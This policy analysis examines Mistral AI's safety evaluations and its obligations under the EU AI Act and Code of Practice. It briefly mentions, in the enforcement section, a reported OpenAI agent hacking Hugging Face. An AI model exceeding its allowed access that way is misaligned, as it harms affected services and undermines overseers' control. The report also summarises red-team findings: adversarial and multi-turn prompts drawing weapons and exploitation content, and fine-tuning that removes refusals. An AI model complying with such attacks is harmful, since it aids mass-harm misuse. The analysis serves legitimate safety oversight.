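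The timing suggests the criticism had some effect, though Mistral may have planned these tests anyway. After Röttger published his results, the company added a note to its release page saying it wanted to make the model suitable for "environments requiring moderated outputs". The paper also presents guardrails as an option for "front-facing applications". In both places, Mistral was mainly addressing companies that wanted to build products, which fits the customer explanation.

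### Mixtral, Pixtral and Magistral

Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, was a stronger candidate for serious testing. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) cites a public leaderboard on which its chat version beat every other open model and GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4.

"Mixtral of Experts" reports safety results only for social bias. On BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotypes about nine characteristics such as age and religion, Mixtral answered 56.0% correctly, against 51.5% for Llama 2 70B. BOLD uses 23,679 prompts to compare the tone of what a model writes about different groups. Mixtral was more positive than Llama 2 in three of the five areas, equal on race and less positive on religious ideology. Mistral ran both tests to find flaws that later training could correct, but neither measures whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

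Under the marginal-risk argument, a developer about to release the best open model should compare it with the next best in each hazardous field. Mixtral would probably have passed a biology comparison easily, since it scored 70.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and Llama 2 70B, which people could already download, scored 69.9%. Its lead in programming was much larger, at 40.2% to 29.3% on the HumanEval benchmark, so a test of cyber skills would have been more informative.

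Mistral's next paper is strong evidence that the company knew how to evaluate models. *Pixtral 12B* (Agrawal, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) describes a new benchmark of 92 conversations about charts, tables and documents, which the researchers built to test Pixtral 12B, a model that reads images as well as text. They published their prompts and code, and showed how much a model's score can depend on how its answers are marked. Meta's Llama 3.2 11B scored 14.8% on a chart-reading test when its answers had to follow the required format exactly, and 78.5% when the right answer could appear anywhere in the response, a rule the researchers considered too generous.

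Dangerous-capability tests have the same problem, because a capable model can look harmless if testers prompt it poorly or grade its answers too strictly. Mistral clearly had people who understood this. A biology test also needs biologists, but a company that can design its own benchmark can hire some or use somebody else's test. The lack of a safety evaluation in Pixtral's paper therefore looks more like a matter of priorities than of skill.

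Magistral, the company's first reasoning model, was a much bigger jump in ability. Mistral trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward for correct answers. *Magistral* (2025) gives these scores for the larger version, with Mistral Medium 3, the model it started from, for comparison:

| Test | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.8% | 73.6% |
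| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 29.1% | 59.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.6% | 70.8% |

GPQA includes biology and chemistry, but it does not test whether a model can help with weapons. An 11-point gain on expert-level science is a good reason to test for that directly.

The training method was another reason to test. All the problems came from mathematics and programming, and the reward depended on format, correctness, length and language. Mistral also dropped a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, because the model drifted far anyway and the penalty used computing power. Tse and colleagues warn that further training like this can weaken refusals. Mistral's researchers checked for side effects on other abilities. Image understanding mostly held up or improved, instruction following rose from 86.8 to 87.4, and tool use rose from 87.2 to 87.4. The researchers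 do not report checking whether the model still refused harmful requests.

### Large 3 and Small 4

By December 2025 Mistral was publishing much larger models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes Large 3 as equal to the best open-weight models of its type on general prompts. The company released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in two versions, a "base" model and one further trained to follow instructions. A dangerous-capability test would be useful for both, but a refusal rate would mean little for the base version because developers normally teach a model to refuse during the later training.

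The announcement contains no safety results, and the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, found no paper or preprint for Large 3. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* page on the Hub offers a documentation file and classifies both versions as "General Purpose AI Model". The page does not mention systemic risk, which suggests that Mistral places Large 3 in the AI Act's lower tier, which does not require testing for severe risks.

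That classification is plausible. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token, and only those count in the usual estimate of training compute. To reach the Act's threshold, Mistral would have had to train it on about

10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.1 × 10^10) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13 tokens,

or 41 trillion. The hardware points to a similar conclusion. Mistral trained the model on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, each of which can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, which is a guess, they would need about 14 weeks to reach 10^25 operations. Mistral could easily have stopped before then, but outsiders can't check, because the Index found no information about the training data either.

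According to Epoch's 2024 estimates, an older Mistral Large may have been above the threshold. Because Mistral released that model before August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Act may therefore not yet have required Mistral to test any of its models for systemic risk when it released Large 3. The lack of published results is what one would expect if the company tests only what the law requires, or if customers weren't asking for results.

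Small 4 followed in March 2026, combining reasoning, image understanding and agentic coding, for which Mistral had previously sold separate models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) reports speed, cost and benchmark scores but no safety results. The model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, recommends the model for coding, research and further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so a developer that encourages it has more reason to find out what the model can do without them.

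Mistral might not need to test every release separately, which would be expensive for a company with so many models. Its three Ministral 3 models, released alongside Large 3, all derive from the larger Mistral Small 3.1. *Ministral 3* (2026) explains that the researchers repeatedly cut parameters from that model and trained each smaller version to imitate it. A dangerous-capability test of the original would give a rough idea of the smaller models' knowledge. Mistral would still have to check the versions it later trained to reason, since that training can add abilities the original lacked.

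### The moderation service and Shieldstral

Mistral has put more public effort into tools that help customers filter content. In November 2024 it launched a moderation service, a separate model that sorts text into nine categories. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) says that the company's chatbot, Le Chat, already used the service, and that "system level guardrails" (filters around a model) "are critical to protecting downstream deployments". Mistral later released a second version, Mistral Moderation 2.

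Mistral AI's new model, Shieldstral, lets customers write their own rule for judging content, because a fixed list of categories does not suit every customer. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), published on 4 August, gives the example of text that can be acceptable in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. Each request has three parts: instructions on context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the text or image to judge.

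Shieldstral answers with a number between 0 and 1. Like other language models, it calculates a raw score for each possible next word. Mistral keeps only the scores for "yes" and "no" and converts them:

safety score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no).

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, the result is about 0.88. A cautious customer might block everything above 0.5, while a more permissive one might set the limit at 0.9 and let this item through.

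Teaching the model to apply rules that weren't in its training data was the hard part. Public safety datasets use incompatible labels, so Mistral converted them all into the same three-part format and varied the wording. It also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one, such as by threatening somebody without insulting them. A classifier that has learned only to spot unpleasant language will fail on these texts.

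Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Shieldstral* that the model matches or beats much larger classifiers with fixed categories, some of which are seven times its size, according to the announcement. Mistral published the weights, so companies can run the filter on their own hardware without sending their data to anyone.

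Shieldstral is a useful product, but it isn't a catastrophic-risk test, because it evaluates a piece of content and not the model that wrote it. Mistral gives the example of a cybersecurity tool and a mental-health platform. These two customers would write different rules, so Shieldstral might allow an explanation of a software flaw for one and block it for the other. If both use the same language model, its ability to exploit the flaw is identical.

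Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also leave out the Shieldstral filter. Even on a service that uses it, Shieldstral checks one prompt, one response or one prompt-response pair at a time, so it could miss a dangerous project that a user has split into many innocent-looking questions.

Shieldstral could still help with one part of catastrophic-risk testing. It can recognise refusals, so testers could use it to mark thousands of answers and calculate a refusal rate.

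Mistral announced Shieldstral two days after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the technical report dates from July and the announcement is entirely about product needs. Mistral's work since 2023 fits customer demand better than regulatory pressure, because it went from three categories to nine and then to rules that customers write themselves.

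### What outsiders found

When Mistral released its first model, it predicted on its website that open models would let public institutions and private companies "audit generative systems for flaws". Outsiders later tested its models, and several results were poor.

The most alarming results came from Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and therefore benefits when models look unsafe. Its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (May 2025) covers two models that read images, Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large. The testers wrote 500 adversarial prompts about child sexual exploitation and 200 about CBRN weapons, and people helped review the responses. On average, 68% of the prompts produced harmful content, as did 90% of the CBRN prompts.

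Enkrypt AI also ran the tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It reports that Mistral's models were 60 times more likely than those two to produce material about child sexual exploitation. For CBRN, it gives the ratio as 18 in one place and 40 in another. If the 90% figure applies to Pixtral Large, a ratio of 18 means that the competitors failed on about 10 of the 200 prompts, and a ratio of 40 means that they failed on 4 or 5, so a difference of five or six answers could explain the discrepancy.

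The report has other inconsistencies. One passage lists the subjects of the CBRN prompts as chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science, while another lists chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The summary also names an older Claude model as the comparison. These inconsistencies make the exact ratios unreliable, but they can't plausibly explain a gap between 90% and about 5%. Mistral's safeguards were much weaker than those of the two American models.

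It is harder to say how dangerous the answers were. Enkrypt AI says its reviewers considered the quality of responses, but it published only the share of attacks that succeeded. That figure does not measure uplift, because a detailed and confident answer about a chemical weapon may be wrong or may repeat what is in a library book. The high success rate makes an uplift test more urgent, because it means refusals would not reliably keep users from getting whatever dangerous information the models could provide.

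Enkrypt AI made little use of the openness that Mistral had promoted. It accessed Pixtral Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform, as it could have done with a closed model.

Mistral did much better in tests by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* page rates the first Mistral Large "Very Good" overall in English, the second-highest of five grades. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* page gives the November 2024 update of Large 2 the same overall grade in French. The tests covered hazards including child sexual exploitation, defamation, hate and "indiscriminate weapons", a category that covers the four CBRN types and explosives.

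The grades are more lenient than they sound. In the French test, a model earns "Very Good" in the weapons category with anything from 0.1% to 15.1% unsafe responses, so it could answer one weapons request in seven unsafely and still get that grade. That rate may be tolerable for defamation, but it is poor protection against requests for help with a nerve agent. MLCommons also ran the French test with a filter on the model's output, so the result applies to a product with such a filter, not to the bare weights.

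Other testers reached nearly the opposite verdict on Large 2. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* found that the great majority of attacks spread over several messages succeeded. 0din's *Mistral Large* page, a security scoreboard, rates the model "High Risk" and counts 391 vulnerabilities, but it deserves little weight because it is undated and describes its evaluations only as random. The first result is more informative. It is compatible with the good grade from MLCommons, because a model can handle most requests well with a filter and still comply with a persistent attacker without one.

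All these testers, from Röttger onwards, measured safeguards. Their results show that Mistral's earlier models were easy to misuse, but not whether misusing them would have helped anyone cause mass harm.

### What other developers published

Mistral presented its first model in 2023 as an alternative to Llama 2, which made Llama 2 the natural comparison. Röttger told 404 Media that safety had been "a key design principle" for Llama 2, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their system prompt followed Meta's example. Mistral therefore knew how another open-weight developer approached safety, and chose a lighter version that interfered with fewer harmless requests.

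By 2025 the difference was much larger. In August, OpenAI published its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Mistral's announcement of Large 3 four months later included no comparable tests. OpenAI had far more money and staff, but Mistral could have run a much cheaper test, such as an existing biology benchmark on a copy of Large 3 with its refusals removed.

Mistral looks more ordinary when compared with other companies that publish weights, whose models mostly did badly in Paskov and colleagues' review. But Z.AI, which competes directly with Mistral for users of open models, tested GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Mistral's *Models & inference* documentation lists GLM-5.3 alongside Mistral's own models. An open-weight developer could therefore test before release and still compete.

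OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little biological risk, even if attackers trained it for harmful use. Mistral AI reports that Small 4 matches or beats the larger gpt-oss model on three benchmarks. If Small 4 has similar abilities, releasing it seven months later probably added little risk either, because attackers could already download gpt-oss.

But the comparison is limited, because the two benchmarks that Mistral discusses in detail test programming and the handling of long documents, so they provide almost no evidence about virology. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's biology data, though with little effect, and nobody outside Mistral knows what went into Small 4. The comparison is least reassuring about cyberattacks, since Mistral built Small 4 partly as a coding agent and reports that it beats gpt-oss at programming.

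## What Mistral promised at Seoul and under the EU Code of Practice

Mistral has twice promised to do the kind of testing that is missing from its published documents, first by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and then by signing the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. The Seoul commitments were not legally binding, but they included a promise to publish a policy. The Code is backed by law, but most of what a company writes under it goes only to the regulator.

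The Code's safety chapter applies only to models in the AI Act's upper tier. Mistral may have had no new model in that tier until Large 4 in October 2026, and whether Large 4 qualifies depends on a number Mistral has not published.

### The Seoul promise

Sixteen companies signed at first. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would stay within them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough.

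Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies vowed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments were still adding companies to the list on 7 February, a few days before the summit opened.

Mistral does not appear to have published a framework by the Paris summit or since. It may have written one for internal use, but that would not keep its promise to publish. Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses, published a framework, although the framework scored badly in Stelling and colleagues' study. A company like Mistral could therefore have met the deadline with a fairly modest document.

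A framework would have been awkward for Mistral to write because frameworks have to specify which results would stop a release, and Mensch saw no risk in publishing models.

Mistral signed before the AI Act entered into force, so it had no legal obligation under the Act to do so. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed at the same summit, and France was about to host the next one, so a refusal by France's best-known AI company would have been conspicuous. Safety-community norms and French politics are both plausible reasons for the signature, but neither was enough to get Mistral to publish a framework.

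### Signing the Code

The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. Mistral signed it that month, according to Europe Alternatives, an unofficial software directory that is the best available source for the date. If that is right, Mistral signed within four weeks of joining the call for a two-year pause.

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies can sign them separately. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026 and that xAI signed only the safety chapter. It lists Mistral as a signatory without mentioning any such limit, so Mistral probably signed all three.

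Signing required little of Mistral at the time. The company had two years to bring its existing models into compliance, and refusing to sign would not have removed its legal duties. The signature is therefore weak evidence that Mistral had changed its mind about regulating models.

### Who wrote the safety chapter

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page carries a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs, who describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the European Commission. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and the vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Anka Reuel, Alexander Zacherl, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung.

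Several of them had close ties to the safety community. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Privitera was one of its lead writers. Anderljung works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how to regulate advanced models. Others, such as Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had different backgrounds.

They also had the AI companies' own frameworks to build on. Siméon Campos, whose organisation SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, had tried to combine the laboratories' practices with conventional risk management. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, he said the Code had largely improved on that attempt. The resemblance to the Seoul commitments is easy to see:

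| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Code's safety chapter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Published safety framework | Framework sent to the AI Office without redactions |
| Risks | Severe risks, without a fixed list | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies |
| Limits | Thresholds for unacceptable risk | Measurable risk tiers with a safety margin |
| If risk is too high | No development or deployment | No release, or restriction, withdrawal or recall |
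| Outside evaluators | Use their results where appropriate | Required, with two exceptions |
| Incidents | No reporting deadlines | First report within 2 to 15 days |

The Code kept the basic idea of a framework with limits set in advance, and added named risks, rules for test quality, and a regulator who can check the answers. By signing it, Mistral accepted a testing method that drew heavily on the work of people and companies it had publicly disagreed with.

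The written standard is also high. Companies must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice. In METR's reading, the framework must describe how the company will identify, analyse and judge risks, and how it will protect the public and the model.

### From a framework to a release decision

In the framework, the developer has to state when it will run quick evaluations during training, what risk it would accept, and which protections it would add as its models improve. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next risk tier and disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions. Mistral's disclosure about outside influence would be very useful for judging the role of industrial politics, but the full framework goes to the AI Office.

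Next, the developer lists the risks from its model. It considers broad areas such as public health, security and fundamental rights, and adds the four compulsory risks, which the chapter defines roughly as follows:

- **CBRN:** The model makes such weapons significantly easier to develop or use, or makes an attack more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
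- **Cyber offence:** The model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing exploits automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For example, a small group might download a model, remove its refusals and use it to fix failed experiments with a pathogen. The developer then evaluates the model, works out how its abilities could lead to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

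The evaluations can include question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. Developers must also do some open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities.

The most demanding rule for an open-weight developer is that testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in the scenario could. Those attackers could fine-tune a downloaded copy of Large 4, so Mistral would have to do the same or find an equally effective method. Samwald and colleagues list refusals and software bugs among the problems that can make a model look less capable than it is.

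Evaluators need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need enough computing power and time. The chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

After the tests, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Suppose a company starts its second tier at 60 points on a virology test and allows a six-point margin in case the test misses some of a model's ability. A model that scores 56 would have to count as second-tier, because its true score could be as high as 62.

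The company chooses the 60 and the six itself. It has to justify them to the AI Office, but a company that wanted an easy result could set generous limits and argue for them. Even a generous limit has some value, because the company has to write it in a framework that it gives the AI Office before release.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, then add protections and repeat the assessment. Protections must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the model is released. Recall and refusal training are of little use for open weights, so the developer can rely mainly on evidence that the model cannot do much harm, or on delaying publication, which the chapter lists as a possible safety measure.

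Developers must also protect a model from theft until they publish its weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anyone can already download. Mistral could not easily have claimed this exemption for Large 4, because its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that the model was the best open-weight model for coding and cybersecurity.

### Outside evaluators

In addition to the developer's own testing, qualified independent evaluators must test the model unless the developer searches early for suitable evaluators and finds none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that counts as a safe reference.

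Mistral could use the similarity exception for many small models, but probably not for Large 4. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Mistral calls Large 4 its most capable model, so its older models would be poor references. A Chinese rival such as GLM-5.3 would be a closer match in ability, but a recent model can serve as a reference only if it has been through the Code's full assessment and the AI Office has its report. Mistral would also need enough information about the rival to assess it fully, and the rival's weights alone might not provide that.

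An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and the developer does not control its conclusions. A consultancy that earned much of its income from Mistral would not qualify, but a ministry that bought Mistral's software might. The evaluator's expertise also has to match the risk, so a security company that is excellent at testing cyberattacks could not determine whether the model helps with virology.

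Once a model is on the market, its developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing weights is one accepted way to provide access, so Mistral's normal practice already meets part of this requirement. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days.

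### Who sees the results

The developer documents all of this in a Model Report and must send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation so that officials can judge the model's answers. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out all the capabilities they can, which is the important figure for an open model.

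The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The Code of Practice requires the company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and lets it remove sensitive commercial information.

It is harder for an open-weight developer to argue that publication is unnecessary, because anyone can host or modify its model, and those who do need to know the model's capabilities to manage its risks. But the Code's wording lets the company judge first whether publication is necessary. Mistral could therefore comply with the Code privately without keeping its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

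The reporting continues after release. If a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer has two days from learning of its involvement to send a first report. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

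These deadlines are of little use if the developer never hears of an incident, as may well happen when people run Large 4 on private servers. The chapter suggests watching malware collections, software repositories and public forums, which might catch some misuse but would miss a careful attacker.

### Which earlier models are covered

According to CSET, a model counts as general-purpose if its training takes at least 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the upper-tier threshold. A model the size of Mistral 7B would reach 10^23 with about 2.4 trillion training tokens. Most of Mistral's models probably fall between the two thresholds.

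The larger models from 2024 are less certain. Epoch's estimates that year put the first Mistral Large above 10^25. Its successor, Large 2, has 123 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so it would cross the line at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.23 × 10^11) ≈ 1.4 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 14 trillion. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, released the same month, on more than 15 trillion. A similar amount of data would put Large 2 just inside the upper tier, though Mistral has not said how much it used.

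Oddly, the first Mistral Large and Large 2 may be in the upper tier while the much more capable Large 3 stays in the lower one, because the threshold is based on training computation and Large 3 is more efficient.

### Large 4 and the threshold

Large 4 is the first Mistral model for which the classification has immediate consequences. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that it uses 52 billion of its parameters at a time. It would therefore reach the threshold at

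10^25 ÷ (6 × 5.2 × 10^10) ≈ 3.2 × 10^13 tokens,

or 32 trillion. When Mistral previewed the model on 6 October, it gave a figure of 49 billion active parameters, which would raise the answer to 34 trillion. The difference is too small to matter here.

A run of that size would be large but not extraordinary. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. Large 4 would have used about 4.6 × 10^24 operations if trained on as much data as V3, which is less than half the threshold, and 1.1 × 10^25 if trained on as much as Qwen3, which is just above it.

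The hardware provides another estimate. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. Assume that each can do 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the number format commonly used in training, and that Mistral got 35% of that in practice. The cluster would then perform

3,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 operations per second,

and would reach 10^25 in about 35 days.

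The chip count fits what Stock told Nolan about a 10-megawatt cluster in France. That is about 2.6 kilowatts per chip, which is reasonable once cooling, networking and other equipment are included. The 35% utilisation figure is a guess. At 20%, the run would take about 61 days. At 35%, it could take as little as 17 days if Mistral did most of the arithmetic in a less precise format, which these chips process about twice as fast.

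All of these periods are much shorter than the ten months between the releases of Large 3 and the Large 4 preview. Mistral had enough computing power to cross the threshold if the cluster ran for much of that time. But this is only an estimate of the cluster's capacity. Mistral may have received the chips late, or used many of them for smaller models and for customers.

Under the Act's recitals, the legal count extends beyond the initial training run to fine-tuning and synthetic data production meant to improve the model before deployment. After the preview, Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning. If the whole cluster had worked on that at the same 35%, it would have added about 6 × 10^24 operations. The true figure is probably much lower, because reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently and the same infrastructure was serving the preview. Even so, the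 later stages could push a model over the threshold if it was already close after its first run.

Large 4's training compute is more likely than not above 10^25 FLOP, but it would be below that if Mistral trained the model on 15 trillion tokens and did only modest later training. Only Mistral can supply the token count, and Stanford CRFM quotes the company's general position on data as "We do not communicate on our training datasets".

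Mistral could contest the classification even if Large 4's training compute is above the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to Nolan. That gap would help Mistral's case, but Mistral also markets Large 4 as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity, which would weaken it. The Commission could use the same evidence to designate the model if its training compute is below the threshold.

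Mistral had to notify the Commission if it expected to cross the threshold, but it does not appear to have said publicly whether it did. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. An entry for Large 4 would settle the question without revealing how many tokens Mistral used.

### What the Code would have required in October

The public preview of 6 October probably counted as placing Large 4 on the market, since anyone could try the model through Mistral's platform. If it did, and if Large 4 is in the upper tier, the Code required Mistral to finish its framework by 22 September and give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of the preview. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days for the report, until 27 October, if it thinks the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report straight away.

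The version that Mistral published on 29 October was noticeably better. Stanciuc reports that the extra training raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%. That gain in agentic coding is surely relevant to cyber offence. Under the Code, a company must update its report when further training materially changes what a model can do, and must complete the assessment before releasing the changed version.

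Mistral released the weights 17 business days after the preview, counting the release day. That is less than the 20 days the Code suggests for most evaluations. Mistral could still have followed the Code, because a developer can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. Results from biology knowledge tests, for example, might have changed little. But Mistral would have needed good evaluations from before the preview and a quick way to repeat the cyber tests.

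If Large 4 is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, none of these deadlines applied and the same tests would have been voluntary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began days after Stan reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict access to a model.

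The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, and describes supervision until then as very cooperative. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

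The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said they included some developers of the most advanced models. Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was among them. Even a "no" would prove little, because Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers with which it had already been in close contact.

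Her main concern was theft, by people or by an AI system. Theft matters less for a company that intends to publish its weights, except in the months before publication. The Commission's other questions, which are more relevant to Mistral, were how much access outside evaluators get and what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders. It also asked how companies monitor a model's use after release, which would be particularly hard for Mistral to answer.

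More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The Commission may have focused on these American companies because the incidents in the news involved their models, which is a simpler explanation than leniency towards a European champion.

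The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. For example, the AI Office can demand Mistral's token count for Large 4, but it would still need some way to check it.

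## How Mistral Large 4 was tested and released

Mistral tested Large 4 more visibly than any of its earlier models. Before publishing the weights, it gave outsiders a less restricted version to red-team, and it measured how often the model refused harmful requests. The safety results it has published all concern cybersecurity, which was also one of the model's main selling points.

### Three weeks between preview and weights

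On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, which people could use through the company's platform but not download. Mistral said it was red-teaming the model with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities, who would get "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". It published the weights on 29 October.

Giving testers a less moderated version was good practice. The filters on Mistral's platform do not come with a downloaded copy, so testers blocked by them would have learned little about the model Mistral was going to release. But it is unclear how much Mistral reduced the moderation. If it only switched off the filters around the model, the testers still faced the refusals Mistral had trained into the weights, and an attacker could remove those too.

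The timetable is less reassuring. On the first day of the preview, when the testers could hardly have finished, Mistral announced that it would release the weights by the end of the month. It could still have postponed the release over a bad result, but it does not appear to have said what result would have led it to do so.

Most of what is known about the testers' feedback concerns the product. According to Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026), testing with governments and corporate users helped improve the model's performance. Stanciuc reports that early testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks, so Mistral added two shorter reasoning modes. In its release post, Mistral describes working with security vendors to test the model's "strengths in vulnerability reproduction and patching". These accounts describe something closer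 to a customer trial than to red-teaming, which is supposed to look for weaknesses, though red-teamers may have found some that Mistral fixed without announcing it.

Mistral has not named the state authorities. France is the obvious guess, partly because its government is a keen buyer of French AI. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government barred officials from using tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model instead. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, would be a natural tester, but there is no public evidence that it took part.

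Knowing who these authorities are helps explain the tests. A ministry may just have been trying out software it might buy. A security agency that checks whether the model could help someone attack a hospital is doing something much closer to catastrophic-risk testing, and it may know things about real attacks that Mistral does not.

### What the cyber scores measure

Most of the capability scores come from tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models.

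| Test | Preview | Release | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 93% | — | Mistral reports the score without naming a tester |
| CyberGym-E2E | 82% | 79% | Artificial Analysis, as part of its Cyber Index |
| Cyber Index | Top five worldwide | 51% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 28% | 41% | Artificial Analysis, though Mistral later labelled the 28% "self-reported" |
| Refusal of harmful cyber requests | 95% | 96.6% | Mistral |

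Cybench is a set of 40 exercises from security competitions, so a score of 93% means Large 4 solved 37 of them. The benchmark therefore has almost no room left to measure further progress, and its exercises are tidier than real systems.

CyberGym-E2E is more realistic. According to Stanciuc, it uses open-source C and C++ programs that contain real memory errors. The model has to locate each bug, reproduce it and write a patch. Reproducing a bug means triggering it on purpose, which is also the first step in exploiting it.

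Large 4's score on this test fell by three points after three more weeks of training. That probably doesn't mean that it became worse at security work. LeMagIT mentions that Artificial Analysis had revised its tests, and the coding scores also suggest that the preview and release figures are not comparable. At preview, Mistral reported a score of 49.8% on the Coding Agent Index, which was the plain average of three tests (61.7%, 59.4% and 28.3%). The released model gained 13 points on one of them, Terminal-Bench, yet Mistral now reports an index score of 48%. If the index still averages the same three tests, the other two scores must average

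(3 × 48 − 41) ÷ 2 = 51.5%,

compared with about 60.6% before. Either Artificial Analysis changed something or the extra training made Large 4 worse at some coding tasks.

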